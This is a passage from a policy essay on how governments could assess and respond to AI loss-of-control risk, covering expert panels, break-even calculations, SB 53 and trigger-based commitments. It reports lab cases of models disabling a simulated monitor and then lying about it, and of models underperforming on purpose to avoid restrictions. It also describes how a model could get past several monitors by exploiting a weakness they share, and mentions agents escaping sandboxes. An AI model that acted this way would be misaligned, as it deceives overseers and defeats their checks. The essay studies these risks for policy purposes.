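Rasmussen's team could list a reactor's pumps and valves and look up how often similar ones had failed. Nobody can do this for an AI model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training. Estimates that break AI risk into a chain of steps, such as Carlsmith's, resemble event trees but are not based on failure records. Lewis and colleagues accepted personal judgement for individual steps if it came from engineers who knew that type of event well. They advised extra caution where there was no experience, which is the case for most of the steps to an AI catastrophe.

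Unlike pumps, AI safeguards may also fail because the AI they monitor exploits their weaknesses. Suppose a company has three monitoring systems, and each misses 10% of harmful actions in tests. If they fail independently, only one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. But a model that exploits a weakness shared by all three could get past them every time. A saboteur at a nuclear plant could similarly strike when a backup pump is out of order, but WASH-1400 left sabotage out of its calculations. Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards could therefore greatly understate the risk from the kind of AI that the alarmed camp fears.

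Event trees could still help with narrower questions. A company can measure how often agents escape its sandboxes, how often its monitors detect this, and how quickly staff can shut the agents down. An official could ask which single fault would disable several of these defences at once, and which improvement would reduce the risk most. The company could answer both without claiming to know the total risk.

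The earthquake procedure requires only experts who are willing to evaluate models they dislike, not failure rates. LeCun and Hubinger could each defend a view of how advanced AI will behave, and people committed to neither view could judge how much support each has. Deciding whose support counts would be difficult. Seismologists broadly agree on who belongs to their field, but the share of "the informed community" that expects AI to escape control depends on whether that community includes forecasters, safety researchers or everyone who publishes on machine learning. An organiser would have to report the result under several definitions of the community.

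A default assumption about AI risk would rest on less evidence than the one for radiation. The linear model extrapolates from doses known to cause cancer to lower ones, but nobody has measurements of harm from a superintelligence to extrapolate from. Treating a powerful new system as dangerous until its developer shows otherwise would be a decision about who bears the burden of proof. Officials who adopt this rule, or the opposite one, should say in advance what evidence would make them drop it.

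The AEC's 1949 memorandum is the easiest of these precedents to copy. Amodei and Coxon could probably sign a shared list of technical premises about AI, as the commissioners did about the bomb, and then explain separately why one rejects a pause and the other thinks a temporary ban may be necessary. A president who read the result would know which part of the argument more research could settle.

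## Getting an independent assessment of the AI evidence

The atomic energy commissioners of 1949 could list what they agreed on because they had all seen the same secret evidence. A government that wants a similar list for AI needs people who can see the companies' evidence, understand it and report on it without answering to those companies. Two international scientific reports, an agreement on research priorities and several government testing institutes already meet part of this need.

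### Who can advise a government

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), its more than 30 writers, led by Yoshua Bengio, have full discretion over the text. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers, who gave technical feedback but, unlike governments reviewing the climate panel's summaries, could not block a sentence. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, is not among the 29.

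The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and told it to document both consensus and disagreement. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General proposed 40, no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and UN officials cannot review or change their findings. The panel published its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in July. Members wrote it in three months, with one three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones, and put off wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards. Their full report is due in 2027.

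Neither group tests AI models itself, but government institutes do. Britain set up one of the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Japan and South Korea have institutes too. Their staff are not paid by AI companies, but they rely on those companies for access to unreleased models. The institutes are also not independent of their governments. A minister who has promised voters rapid growth from AI may not welcome an alarming test result from an institute in the same department.

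Singapore has twice brought researchers, companies and government institutes together to agree on what safety research the world most needs. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the views of more than 100 contributors, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. They want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, secure access for outside evaluators, and ways to check the AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI systems. People can agree on these priorities even if they disagree about the danger. For example, someone who shares LeCun's view that the Hugging Face break-in resulted from bad engineering would also want better sandboxes.

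| Body | Task | Who chooses the people | Host and funding | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | summarise evidence on emerging risks, without recommending policy | governments nominate advisers; the chair leads the writers | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute Bengio founded, run the secretariat | advisers, companies and civil society comment; the writers decide |
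| UN Panel | assess opportunities, risks and impacts every year, except military ones | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | UN secretariat, with help from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | members agree on the text; no UN approval |
| UK AI Security Institute | test advanced models and advise ministers | the government hires staff | UK government | outsiders can check what it publishes |
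| Singapore Consensus | set priorities for technical safety research | organisers invite participants | a Singapore government agency, with the nonprofits Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute | steering committee and participants comment in several rounds |

### Loss of control in the two reports

The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues states that current systems lack the abilities to cause a loss of control. A future system would need those abilities and a tendency to use them. People would also have to deploy it where it had the opportunity, for example with access to cloud computing or an energy grid. According to the report, experts disagree about the overall risk because they have different expectations about AI systems' abilities, tendencies and deployment.

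Much of the evidence comes from laboratories. One model, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about what it had done. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that a high score would restrict their release. Models that misbehaved like this typically failed in basic ways, or the researchers caught them. None combined all the necessary abilities over a long period in the real world.

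The chapter gives no probability of loss of control and no graded confidence levels like the climate panel's. The authors conclude only that there is not enough evidence to tell whether the abilities and tendencies of today's systems would grow into a loss of control in future ones. That conclusion is defensible, but an official cannot tell from it whether the authors think the probability is 1% or 50%.

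The series has also become less exact about who disagrees with whom. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), divided experts into three groups: those who think loss of control is implausible, those who think it is likely, and those who give it a modest likelihood but want to prepare because the harm could be so great. The second edition has only two groups because it combines everyone who thinks the risk deserves attention. This puts a researcher who expects loss of control in the same group as one who gives it a 2% chance.

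*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the Safety Report's description of the three groups. In the 2026 chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues call assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". That warning is useful, but readers would not learn from it that some experts find the whole scenario implausible.

The UN Panel is briefer on the subject and more alarming. It writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI agents more freedom, and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately, but it cites no source for either statement. It adds that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. This is true, but it would be true whether the risk were 50% or one in a million. The Panel's only source for the claim that reliable methods of keeping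 control remain underdeveloped is a 2015 paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and others. The claim is probably right, but the Panel should have supported it with newer work from more than one camp.

The members do not mention that some experts consider loss of control implausible, or repeat the Safety Report's judgement that current systems are incapable of it. They may have changed their minds about current systems because of evidence from early 2026, but they do not say so. They also leave the likelihood of loss of control off their list of questions that science cannot yet answer with confidence, though they offer the list only as examples.

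The same people describe disagreement well when they turn to economics. They report one estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, others that it will raise output by 5% to 7%, and a full-automation scenario in which output rises tenfold while real wages fall sharply. They explain that the forecasts differ because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and whether it will create new kinds of work.

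The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the report, presumably meaning "not unanimous." No member has to endorse every point. But readers cannot see which points anyone rejected, so the disclaimer protects the members without telling the public where they disagree. The Panel has so far documented the concern about loss of control but not the disagreement over it. Its members deserve some patience because they had only three months to cover seven broad subjects, and they can correct this omission in 2027.

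People who read only the publicity will get a different picture again. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, says that the risks to societies, to security "and to our species" are too high, but the report has no finding about a threat to the species. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources errs in the other direction on its web page about the second Safety Report, *International AI safety report 2026*. Its example of an AI malfunction is a system giving misleading information, and it leaves out loss of control.

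### How independent are they?

Bengio, one of the best-known scientists worried about existential risk from AI, chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Two of the Singapore document's three lead writers also worked on the Safety Report, and the UN Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its safety claims. An official who finds the same conclusion in all three documents should therefore count it as one well-reviewed opinion with some support, not as three opinions.

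The UN Panel's members elected Bengio, and the Safety Report's writers share control of the text, which is a good reply to the suspicion that his views have shaped everything. Barring every scientist with a known opinion would also exclude most of those who have studied the question. But the Safety Report's chair has ultimate responsibility for it, and even an impartial chair influences which questions come first. Appointing a sceptical co-chair would be a better safeguard than seeking a chair with no opinions.

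Sceptics took part in the Safety Report. Narayanan and Dietterich were senior advisers and Kapoor was one of the writers, alongside advisers such as Hinton and Stuart Russell who are much more worried. LeCun and Marcus, at one end of the dispute, and Yudkowsky and Soares, at the other, are not among the contributors. A sceptic could point out that several writers work for organisations that exist to study or reduce the risks of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. The report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, so Narayanan's involvement does not mean he agrees with the chapter on loss of control.

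Bengio is the only member of the UN Panel who is prominent in the dispute about existential risk. The General Assembly wanted a mix of regions and disciplines, which makes sense for most of the Panel's work, on subjects such as health, jobs, languages and children. But it also means a government should not rely on the Panel alone for an account of this dispute.

All of these bodies depend on evidence from companies. In the United Nations report, the members complain that companies largely design the tests of their own models and that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The Safety Report marks industry sources with an asterisk, including some of its main evidence about deception. Independent testing helps, but it can lag behind new models. For example, the Safety Report's chart on the ability of AI to copy itself to new computers reproduces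 results from the UK AI Security Institute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The two models did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at other steps, but both companies had newer models on the market by the time the report appeared.

Speed is harder to fix. The Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025. The UN Panel cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, then a year after the evidence stops, AI will be able to complete tasks this many times as long:

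Doubling every seven months: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

Doubling every four months: 2^(12/4) = 8

The Safety Report's example of what agents could do reliably was some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By this calculation, the task length would be between 1 hour 40 minutes and 4 hours a year later. In fact, by June 2026 METR could no longer find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5. The Hugging Face break-in happened after both reports were published.

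The Panel can publish short briefs between its annual reports, which should help. But haste also has drawbacks, as its members met their deadline by postponing the outside consultation that might have shown them their account of loss of control was one-sided.

### What governments did with conflicting advice in 2026

The General Assembly had created the UN Panel by consensus, but the United States objected to the appointment of its members in February. It asked for a recorded vote and, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, argued that the UN had overreached its mandate by creating the Panel. Newsday reported that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 members did not vote. The American objection was about the UN's powers, not the science of AI. Two Americans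 still serve on the Panel in a personal capacity, but the government with the most influence over frontier AI companies has no stake in the Panel's findings and can easily ignore them.

On 12 June, 19 days before the Panel published anything, the US government issued an export-control directive that cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Export controls protect national security, so a government can impose them without deciding whether AI might ever escape human control. It can act on a narrower danger for which it has better evidence. But unless an order like this exempts foreign evaluators, it prevents an ally's testing institute from examining the models that worry people most.

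After Coxon's resignation in September, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", Axios reported. Legislators need such briefings, and any senator may arrange one, but the sponsor of a ban should not be the only person choosing the speakers. If supporters and opponents of the ban each chose half the speakers, senators would be more likely to hear where experts disagree.

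President Trump took differing positions on AI within ten weeks. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The Washington Examiner reported on 4 October that he had announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported on 19 November that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

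These positions are compatible if the guardrails are light. But anyone advising the administration would want to know whether the evidence, the politics or only the audience changed between September and November, and public remarks like these don't show which. A task force under an intelligence chief can see secrets that no international panel will see, but it is poorly placed to publish its members' disagreements. That makes an open scientific assessment more useful alongside it.

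### Lessons from older panels

*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) compares international scientific panels over several decades. This history is more useful than the paper's approval of the AI Panel's design, which carries little weight because Velasco works for the UN office that coordinates the AI Panel's secretariat.

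Their best example of independence is the UN committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955. It evaluates the effects of radiation and leaves other bodies to set the safety standards, which has helped it keep its scientific authority for seven decades. Its money comes from the UN's regular budget, which makes it secure but limits its size. The climate panel can do more because it accepts voluntary contributions, but it depends on donors who may influence its priorities or timetable. The AI Panel has also started out with donor funding.

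The most instructive failure the paper describes is an assessment of agricultural science by more than 400 experts, which ran from 2005 to 2008. Their reports favoured ecological methods over industrial farming, and the United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected the final assessment. Velasco and colleagues blame differing economic interests and entrenched policies. Another likely reason is that the experts went beyond the evidence by recommending a kind of farming, a choice that depends partly on values.

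The paper also draws on the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who described an early stage in which a field has many competing theories and no agreed ground rules. It treats scientific consensus as a foundation for stable policy and notes that there is no consensus yet about what AI is or what it will do. If the study of superintelligence is still at this stage, a panel that looks only for common ground will find little and may exaggerate it. The panel would do better to describe the competing theories and the observations that could distinguish between them.

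### Model terms of reference

A government could give the following instructions to a national panel, or ask an existing body to adopt them. The numbers are suggestions.

1. Answer one conditional question: if a company uses present methods to build an AI agent that can do a month of skilled work unaided, how might people permanently lose control of it, and how likely is that within five years of its release? Leave it to others to estimate when such a system will arrive.
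2. Assess the evidence and do not recommend a policy.
3. Appoint 12 members: four who have publicly called the danger serious, four who have publicly called it small, and four from fields such as computer security and accident investigation who have taken no position. Choose one co-chair from each of the first two groups, and nobody who chairs another AI assessment.
4. Publish every member's employer, shares, grants and earlier statements on the subject. Members may not grade evidence from their own employer or funder.
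5. Pay for the work from a public budget fixed for three years, and accept no money from AI companies or campaign groups.
6. Give the panel the power to demand test results, incident logs and details of safeguards, including results that companies chose not to publish. Let members with security clearance read what must stay secret, and list everything that a company refused to provide.
7. Grade the evidence and the agreement for each finding separately. If members give probabilities, print all of them with reasons, and do not publish only an average.
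8. Print minority views next to the finding they dispute, in the summary as well as the full report. One dissenting member is enough. State how many members hold each view.
9. For every finding and every minority view, name an observation that would strengthen it and one that would weaken it.
10. Send the draft to reviewers from both camps and publish their comments with the panel's replies.
11. Finish the first report within six months. Put an expiry date on each finding, and review it within 30 days if one of the named observations occurs.
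12. Require the minister to publish the report unchanged and to explain within 60 days which findings the government accepts.

The eighth and ninth instructions will probably meet the most resistance, because a panel looks more authoritative when it presents a single view. A hypothetical entry on the dispute between Amodei and LeCun shows what an official would gain from them.

| Part of the entry | Text |
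|---|---|
| Finding | Present training methods do not reliably stop capable agents from attacking systems unrelated to their task. |
| Grades | Medium evidence, medium agreement: eight members accept the finding and four reject it. |
| Minority view | The known attacks came from unclear instructions and leaky sandboxes. Ordinary security engineering would have prevented them. |
| What would strengthen the finding | An agent with clear instructions attacks an unrelated target from a sandbox that outside specialists had approved. |
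| What would weaken it | Independent monitors find no such attack in a year of widespread use, including by models that cannot tell when people are watching them. |
| Expires | Six months after publication |

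## Choosing a policy while experts still disagree

Even a well-designed panel will give a minister some findings that a third of its members reject. The minister then faces the evidence dilemma: a rule based on weak evidence may be useless or harmful, but strong evidence may come only after the damage is done. Bengio and colleagues write that the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest. A minister can regulate AI-generated media in the ordinary way because there is already robust evidence about its harms, but loss of control is much harder to regulate.

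### How much evidence should come first?

In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, including Narayanan, argued that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies against it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that this standard can make the evidence harder to get.

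Their main argument is that the existing evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers that a court might later read about. A good safety record can also mislead, as the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights did before it exploded on the tenth.

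Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", alongside a similar passage from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill. The resemblance proves little, because people have said the same about dangers that turned out to be imaginary. Their complaint that five of the 17 authors had not listed their company roles is more substantial, though the group's later work does list such ties.

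The reply's most useful point is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one as of February 2025.

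By July 2025 Bommasani's group was recommending much the same measures: tests before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. The two sides now agree on most of the measures that impose little burden. Their exchange is much less useful for deciding on more burdensome ones, such as a licence or a halt, where an official has to weigh the burden against the risk.

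### A break-even calculation

Suppose a measure costs the United States $50 billion a year and cuts the yearly risk of human extinction from AI by a tenth. An official evaluating it counts only the country's population of about 330 million and values each life at $13 million, close to the figure US agencies use. Agencies base such figures on what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

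The loss is then 330 million × $13 million, or about $4,290 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the yearly risk, p, satisfies

p > $50 billion ÷ (0.1 × $4,290 trillion) ≈ 0.012%

If the measure costs $5 trillion a year, the threshold is a hundred times higher, about 1.2%. The table shows some of the experts' estimates as yearly chances, with each estimate spread evenly over the period it covers.

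| Estimate | Yearly chance | Measure costing $50 billion | Measure costing $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 2023 debate: 0.12% by 2100 | 0.0016% | fails | fails |
| Superforecasters in 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | fails | fails |
| Specialists in 2022: 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | passes | fails |
| Concerned group in the 2023 debate: 20% by 2100 | 0.3% | passes | fails |
| Hubinger in 2026: more than 10% in ten years | more than 1% | passes | passes if his figure is above about 11% |
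| Christiano in 2026: perhaps 20% within a year | 20% | passes | passes |

The $50 billion measure passes on all but the two lowest estimates. It passes on those too if the official counts all 8.2 billion people alive at the same $13 million each, which lowers the threshold to 0.0005%. Whether the $5 trillion measure passes depends on which expert the official relies on. Even among the most worried, Christiano's estimate supports it but the concerned group's does not.

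The conversion is rough because Christiano's figure includes outcomes that many people would survive, and because most alarmed experts expect the danger to peak around the arrival of superintelligence. An estimate for 2100 that looks small when spread over 77 years may therefore imply a much higher risk in the 2030s.

### Testing the assumptions

The assumption that the $50 billion measure removes a tenth of the risk is as much a guess as any p(doom). If it removed only a hundredth, the yearly risk would have to be at least 0.12% to justify it. An international halt costing $5 trillion a year might remove half the risk. Its threshold would then be 0.23%, which is below the concerned group's estimate.

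A measure can also increase the risk. If a licence prevents 10% of the risk but adds back 4% because some developers move to countries with weaker rules, it removes only 6%, and the threshold rises to 0.019%. If it adds back more than 10%, it isn't justified at any estimate of the risk. Someone with a very high p(doom) therefore has the most reason to check that a proposed measure won't increase the risk.

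The benefits lost by slowing AI down should count as part of the cost. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose 200,000 more Americans die each year because slowing AI down held back new treatments. At $13 million per life, those deaths add $2.6 trillion to the cost of the $5 trillion measure and raise its threshold to about 1.8%.

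Very small probabilities of enormous losses cause a different problem. If the official also counts a trillion people who might live in the future, a yearly risk of only about 1 in 260,000 is enough to justify the $5 trillion measure. Nobody can tell a probability that small from zero. An opponent could reply that the measure has a 1-in-100,000 chance of delaying an AI that would have saved humanity from a pandemic, and the same arithmetic would then count against the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments do not worry much about alien invasion, although nobody can prove it impossible.

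There is no agreed solution. A sensible precaution is to calculate a policy's expected benefits and costs both with and without counting future generations, and to distrust any recommendation that depends on a probability too small for evidence to affect. This would exclude some arguments for halting AI development, but not those of people who put the risk at several percent.

### Rules for deep uncertainty

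Officials who do not trust the probabilities at all can use rules that need fewer of them. The best known is the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, which appears in the climate treaty, uncertainty is no excuse for delay. Under its strong form, nobody may start an activity until they have shown that it is safe. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, objects that the strong form forbids everything, because both acting and not acting carry risks. It would forbid developing AI, because AI might kill people, and it would also forbid halting development, because people might die waiting for cures that AI could have helped find. The weak form avoids this problem but does not help officials decide how much to spend.

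Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Sunstein thinks it is usually a terrible rule for regulators, since it ignores both how unlikely the worst outcome is and what they give up to avoid it. He makes an exception for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities and the worst outcome is catastrophic, but even then he is wary if avoiding it means losing enormous gains, which AI may offer. Maximin also gives no reason to prefer one option over another if a secret project could still cause extinction during a halt, because every option then has the same worst outcome.

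Some decision theorists prefer to use a range of probabilities. An official might treat any estimate of yearly risk between 0.0016% and 1% as reasonable, adopt measures that pass across the whole range, and reject those that fail across it. This reflects the disagreement among experts, but it settles only the easy cases. A wide enough range leaves every controversial measure undecided, and a single expert with an extreme estimate can widen it.

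Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for choosing a policy when experts disagree. Analysts use computer models to simulate how a proposed policy would do in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to deal with them, and test it again. They want a policy that does acceptably well in most of the futures, even if it is the best in none. Water managers have used the method to plan for droughts on the Colorado River, where they have good models of rainfall and reservoirs. Nobody has a comparable model of how a law would affect the behaviour of a superintelligence, so for AI the results would depend heavily on which futures the analysts thought of.

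An official can also try to keep options open by avoiding irreversible steps and preparing for choices that may be necessary later. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which Amodei and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao also signed, according to Fortune, calls for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. But keeping one option open may close another. Companies may build a system that makes a slowdown impossible while a government is still building the tools for one. A halt would preserve the choice of whether to build superintelligence, but a country that stopped while a rival continued could lose its influence over how anyone builds it.

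The table applies these rules to three measures, with invented costs and effects. Mandatory incident reporting costs $100 million a year and removes 1% of the risk. Requiring companies to get a licence before their largest training runs costs $50 billion and removes 10%. An international halt costs $5 trillion and removes 50%.

| Rule | Incident reporting | Licence for the largest training runs | International halt |
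|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability, counting American lives | 0.0002% a year: adopt on every estimate above | 0.012%: adopt on the specialists' estimate, reject on the superforecasters' | 0.23%: adopt on the concerned group's estimate, reject on the specialists' |
| Weak precaution | adopt | adopt if the cost seems proportionate | no clear answer, because a halt has serious dangers too |
| Maximin | too weak to prevent the worst outcome | better, if the regulator would refuse a dangerous run | adopt if it would reliably prevent extinction; no answer if secret projects still could cause it |
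| Range of 0.0016% to 1% a year | adopt | undecided | undecided |
| Robust decision making | adopt, and add penalties for futures in which companies hide incidents | adopt if the size limit can change, because small runs may become dangerous | fails where a major power stays out, or where AI would have been safe anyway |
| Keeping options open | adopt, because it gives earlier warning | adopt, because it creates the power to stop a run | prepare the means of verification now and decide later |

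Incident reporting does well because it costs little, but it leaves most of the danger in place. Most of the rules support the licence, usually with conditions. Amodei proposed something close to it in a June 2026 essay that described early government action as at least a year behind the technology. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wants mandatory testing and a legal power to block dangerous deployments. That power would apply when a company releases a model, which is too late if the danger arises during training or in use inside the company. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own lead. None of the rules settles the argument over the halt, because it depends on whether other countries would comply and how dangerous AI is.

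### Policies that produce evidence

A measure that looks too expensive today may be worth its cost once officials know more. Suppose it costs $1 trillion a year and removes a tenth of the risk, so that its threshold is 0.23%. Officials think there is an 80% chance that the yearly risk is 0.01% and a 20% chance that it is 1%. The average is about 0.21%, so they reject the measure. If research could show them which figure was right, they would adopt it in the dangerous case, where it prevents an expected loss of $4.29 trillion. Before they know the answer, the research is worth

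0.2 × ($4.29 trillion − $1 trillion) ≈ $660 billion a year

Real research would give a much less certain answer, and it would be worthless if officials ignored it or it came too late. But even a small fraction of $660 billion would pay for a lot of testing.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the best-known law designed to produce such evidence. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) then supplied the idea behind the new law, "trust but verify", in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state checks what they say.

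The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the main duties that California's SB 53 places on developers of the most advanced models. They must publish a safety framework describing which abilities would make a model dangerous and how they would respond, review it every year, and publish a report with each new model. Every three months, they must send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They may not lie about any of this. Companies must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

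The law might not cover another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Loss of control counts only if it causes injury or major property damage, and Amodei describes the economic damage from that attack as minimal. A model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards also counts, but LeCun and Amodei disagree about whether the agents were only following instructions. Officials who want evidence about loss of control should require reports of near misses, without asking anyone to prove what the model intended.

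The law has other gaps. Its text, which the law firm Sidley reproduces, exempts reports from California's public records act, so outside researchers can't simply request them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. In August 2026 OpenAI itself asked the state to expand the law's safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

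*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment with a group led by Scott Singer, reviews the law after its first year. The group calls the law a critical first step but wants California to build up its testing capacity, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The review is not fully independent, because Singer also helped write the 2025 report that proposed the law's approach. Since working on the review, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

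New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Support for disclosure therefore extends beyond people who fear extinction.

Disclosure is more useful when outsiders can check it. Amodei has promised to give independent evaluators such as METR the same continuing access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warns that such access remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish the details (quoted in Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). A law could fix this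 by letting the government choose the evaluators and guaranteeing their right to publish.

### Commitments triggered by warning signs

People who disagree about what future evidence will show can still agree now on how to respond to particular findings. Bommasani's group notes that governments already use such if-then rules in budget, climate and disaster policy. For AI, a law might require companies to stop training larger models if two independent evaluators find that an agent can copy itself to outside servers, obtain money and avoid shutdown.

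Both sides can see this as a good deal. In the 2023 debate, the median sceptic put the chance of a similar finding by 2030 at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. If the restriction would cost $500 billion, the sceptic's expected cost of agreeing to it in advance is only $5 billion, while the concerned participant gets protection in a case they consider quite likely. But the sceptic would still put the risk by 2100 at only 1% after such a finding, and might regret having agreed to a very expensive response.

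Who sets the trigger matters as much as the trigger itself. Companies know the technology best, but they have a reason to set the trigger high and can revise their own policies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules with an exemption from competition law. A legislature has the authority but acts slowly. It is probably best for a legislature to set the response and a deadline, and for an independent body that includes both camps to define and update the test.

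A test must also be hard to manipulate. Even with confidential evidence, METR could not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. A threshold gives little protection if people can argue for months about whether a model has crossed it. The problem is worse with models that score lower when they have information that a high score would lead to restrictions on them.

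The greatest danger is that the warning comes too late. Suppose it takes two months to confirm a test result, six to issue an order and four to enforce it. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in that year. If the danger begins when an agent can do a month of work alone (about 20 working days), the trigger should be set at two and a half days. The best models may already have passed that point, since METR can no longer find an upper limit to what they can do. Governments can shorten the delay by passing the law and preparing the order beforehand, but a trigger won't help if there is no clear sign of danger before a disaster happens.

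Officials also need to decide when a restriction should end. Finke (2026) examined this question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets out conditions under which the whole treaty would end. An expert council could decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might refuse to sign if the council could overrule their own view of the risk. Companies would also work hard to meet any written condition, whether or not they had made AI safer. Finke recommends a cap for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre.

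### The sceptics' case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help society withstand harm from AI instead of trying to control who may build it. That means fixing insecure software, screening orders for the materials needed to make biological weapons, keeping backups for power grids and hospitals, and training people to respond to attacks.

The strongest argument for this programme is that it works without an accurate forecast. Hospitals with secure computers are safer from criminals, hostile states and runaway AI agents. A government can start without a treaty, and its work will be useful even if existential risk turns out to be negligible. The defences also work against models from countries that ignore agreements, and against freely available models that nobody can recall. Restrictions, by contrast, can leave the most powerful AI with a few companies, so that one theft,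 mistake or abuse of power affects everyone.

Some sceptics also used to argue that there was plenty of time. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that governments should deal with more urgent harms first, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That claim is now out of date. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main reason progress had sped up so much. The case for resilience doesn't depend on having plenty of time, but building it has become more urgent.

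Resilience is weakest against superintelligence, the danger that the alarmed camp fears most. Defenders can repair the weaknesses they know about, but models have already found and exploited software flaws that nobody knew existed. A superintelligence might find new ones faster than people could fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will have powerful AI too. That helps if people can trust their own AI, and experts disagree about whether they can.

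### The worriers' case for an early halt

Supporters of a halt argue that stopping AI development unnecessarily would delay its benefits, while continuing when the danger is real would leave no chance to correct the mistake. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents, which is impossible if the first serious accident kills everyone.

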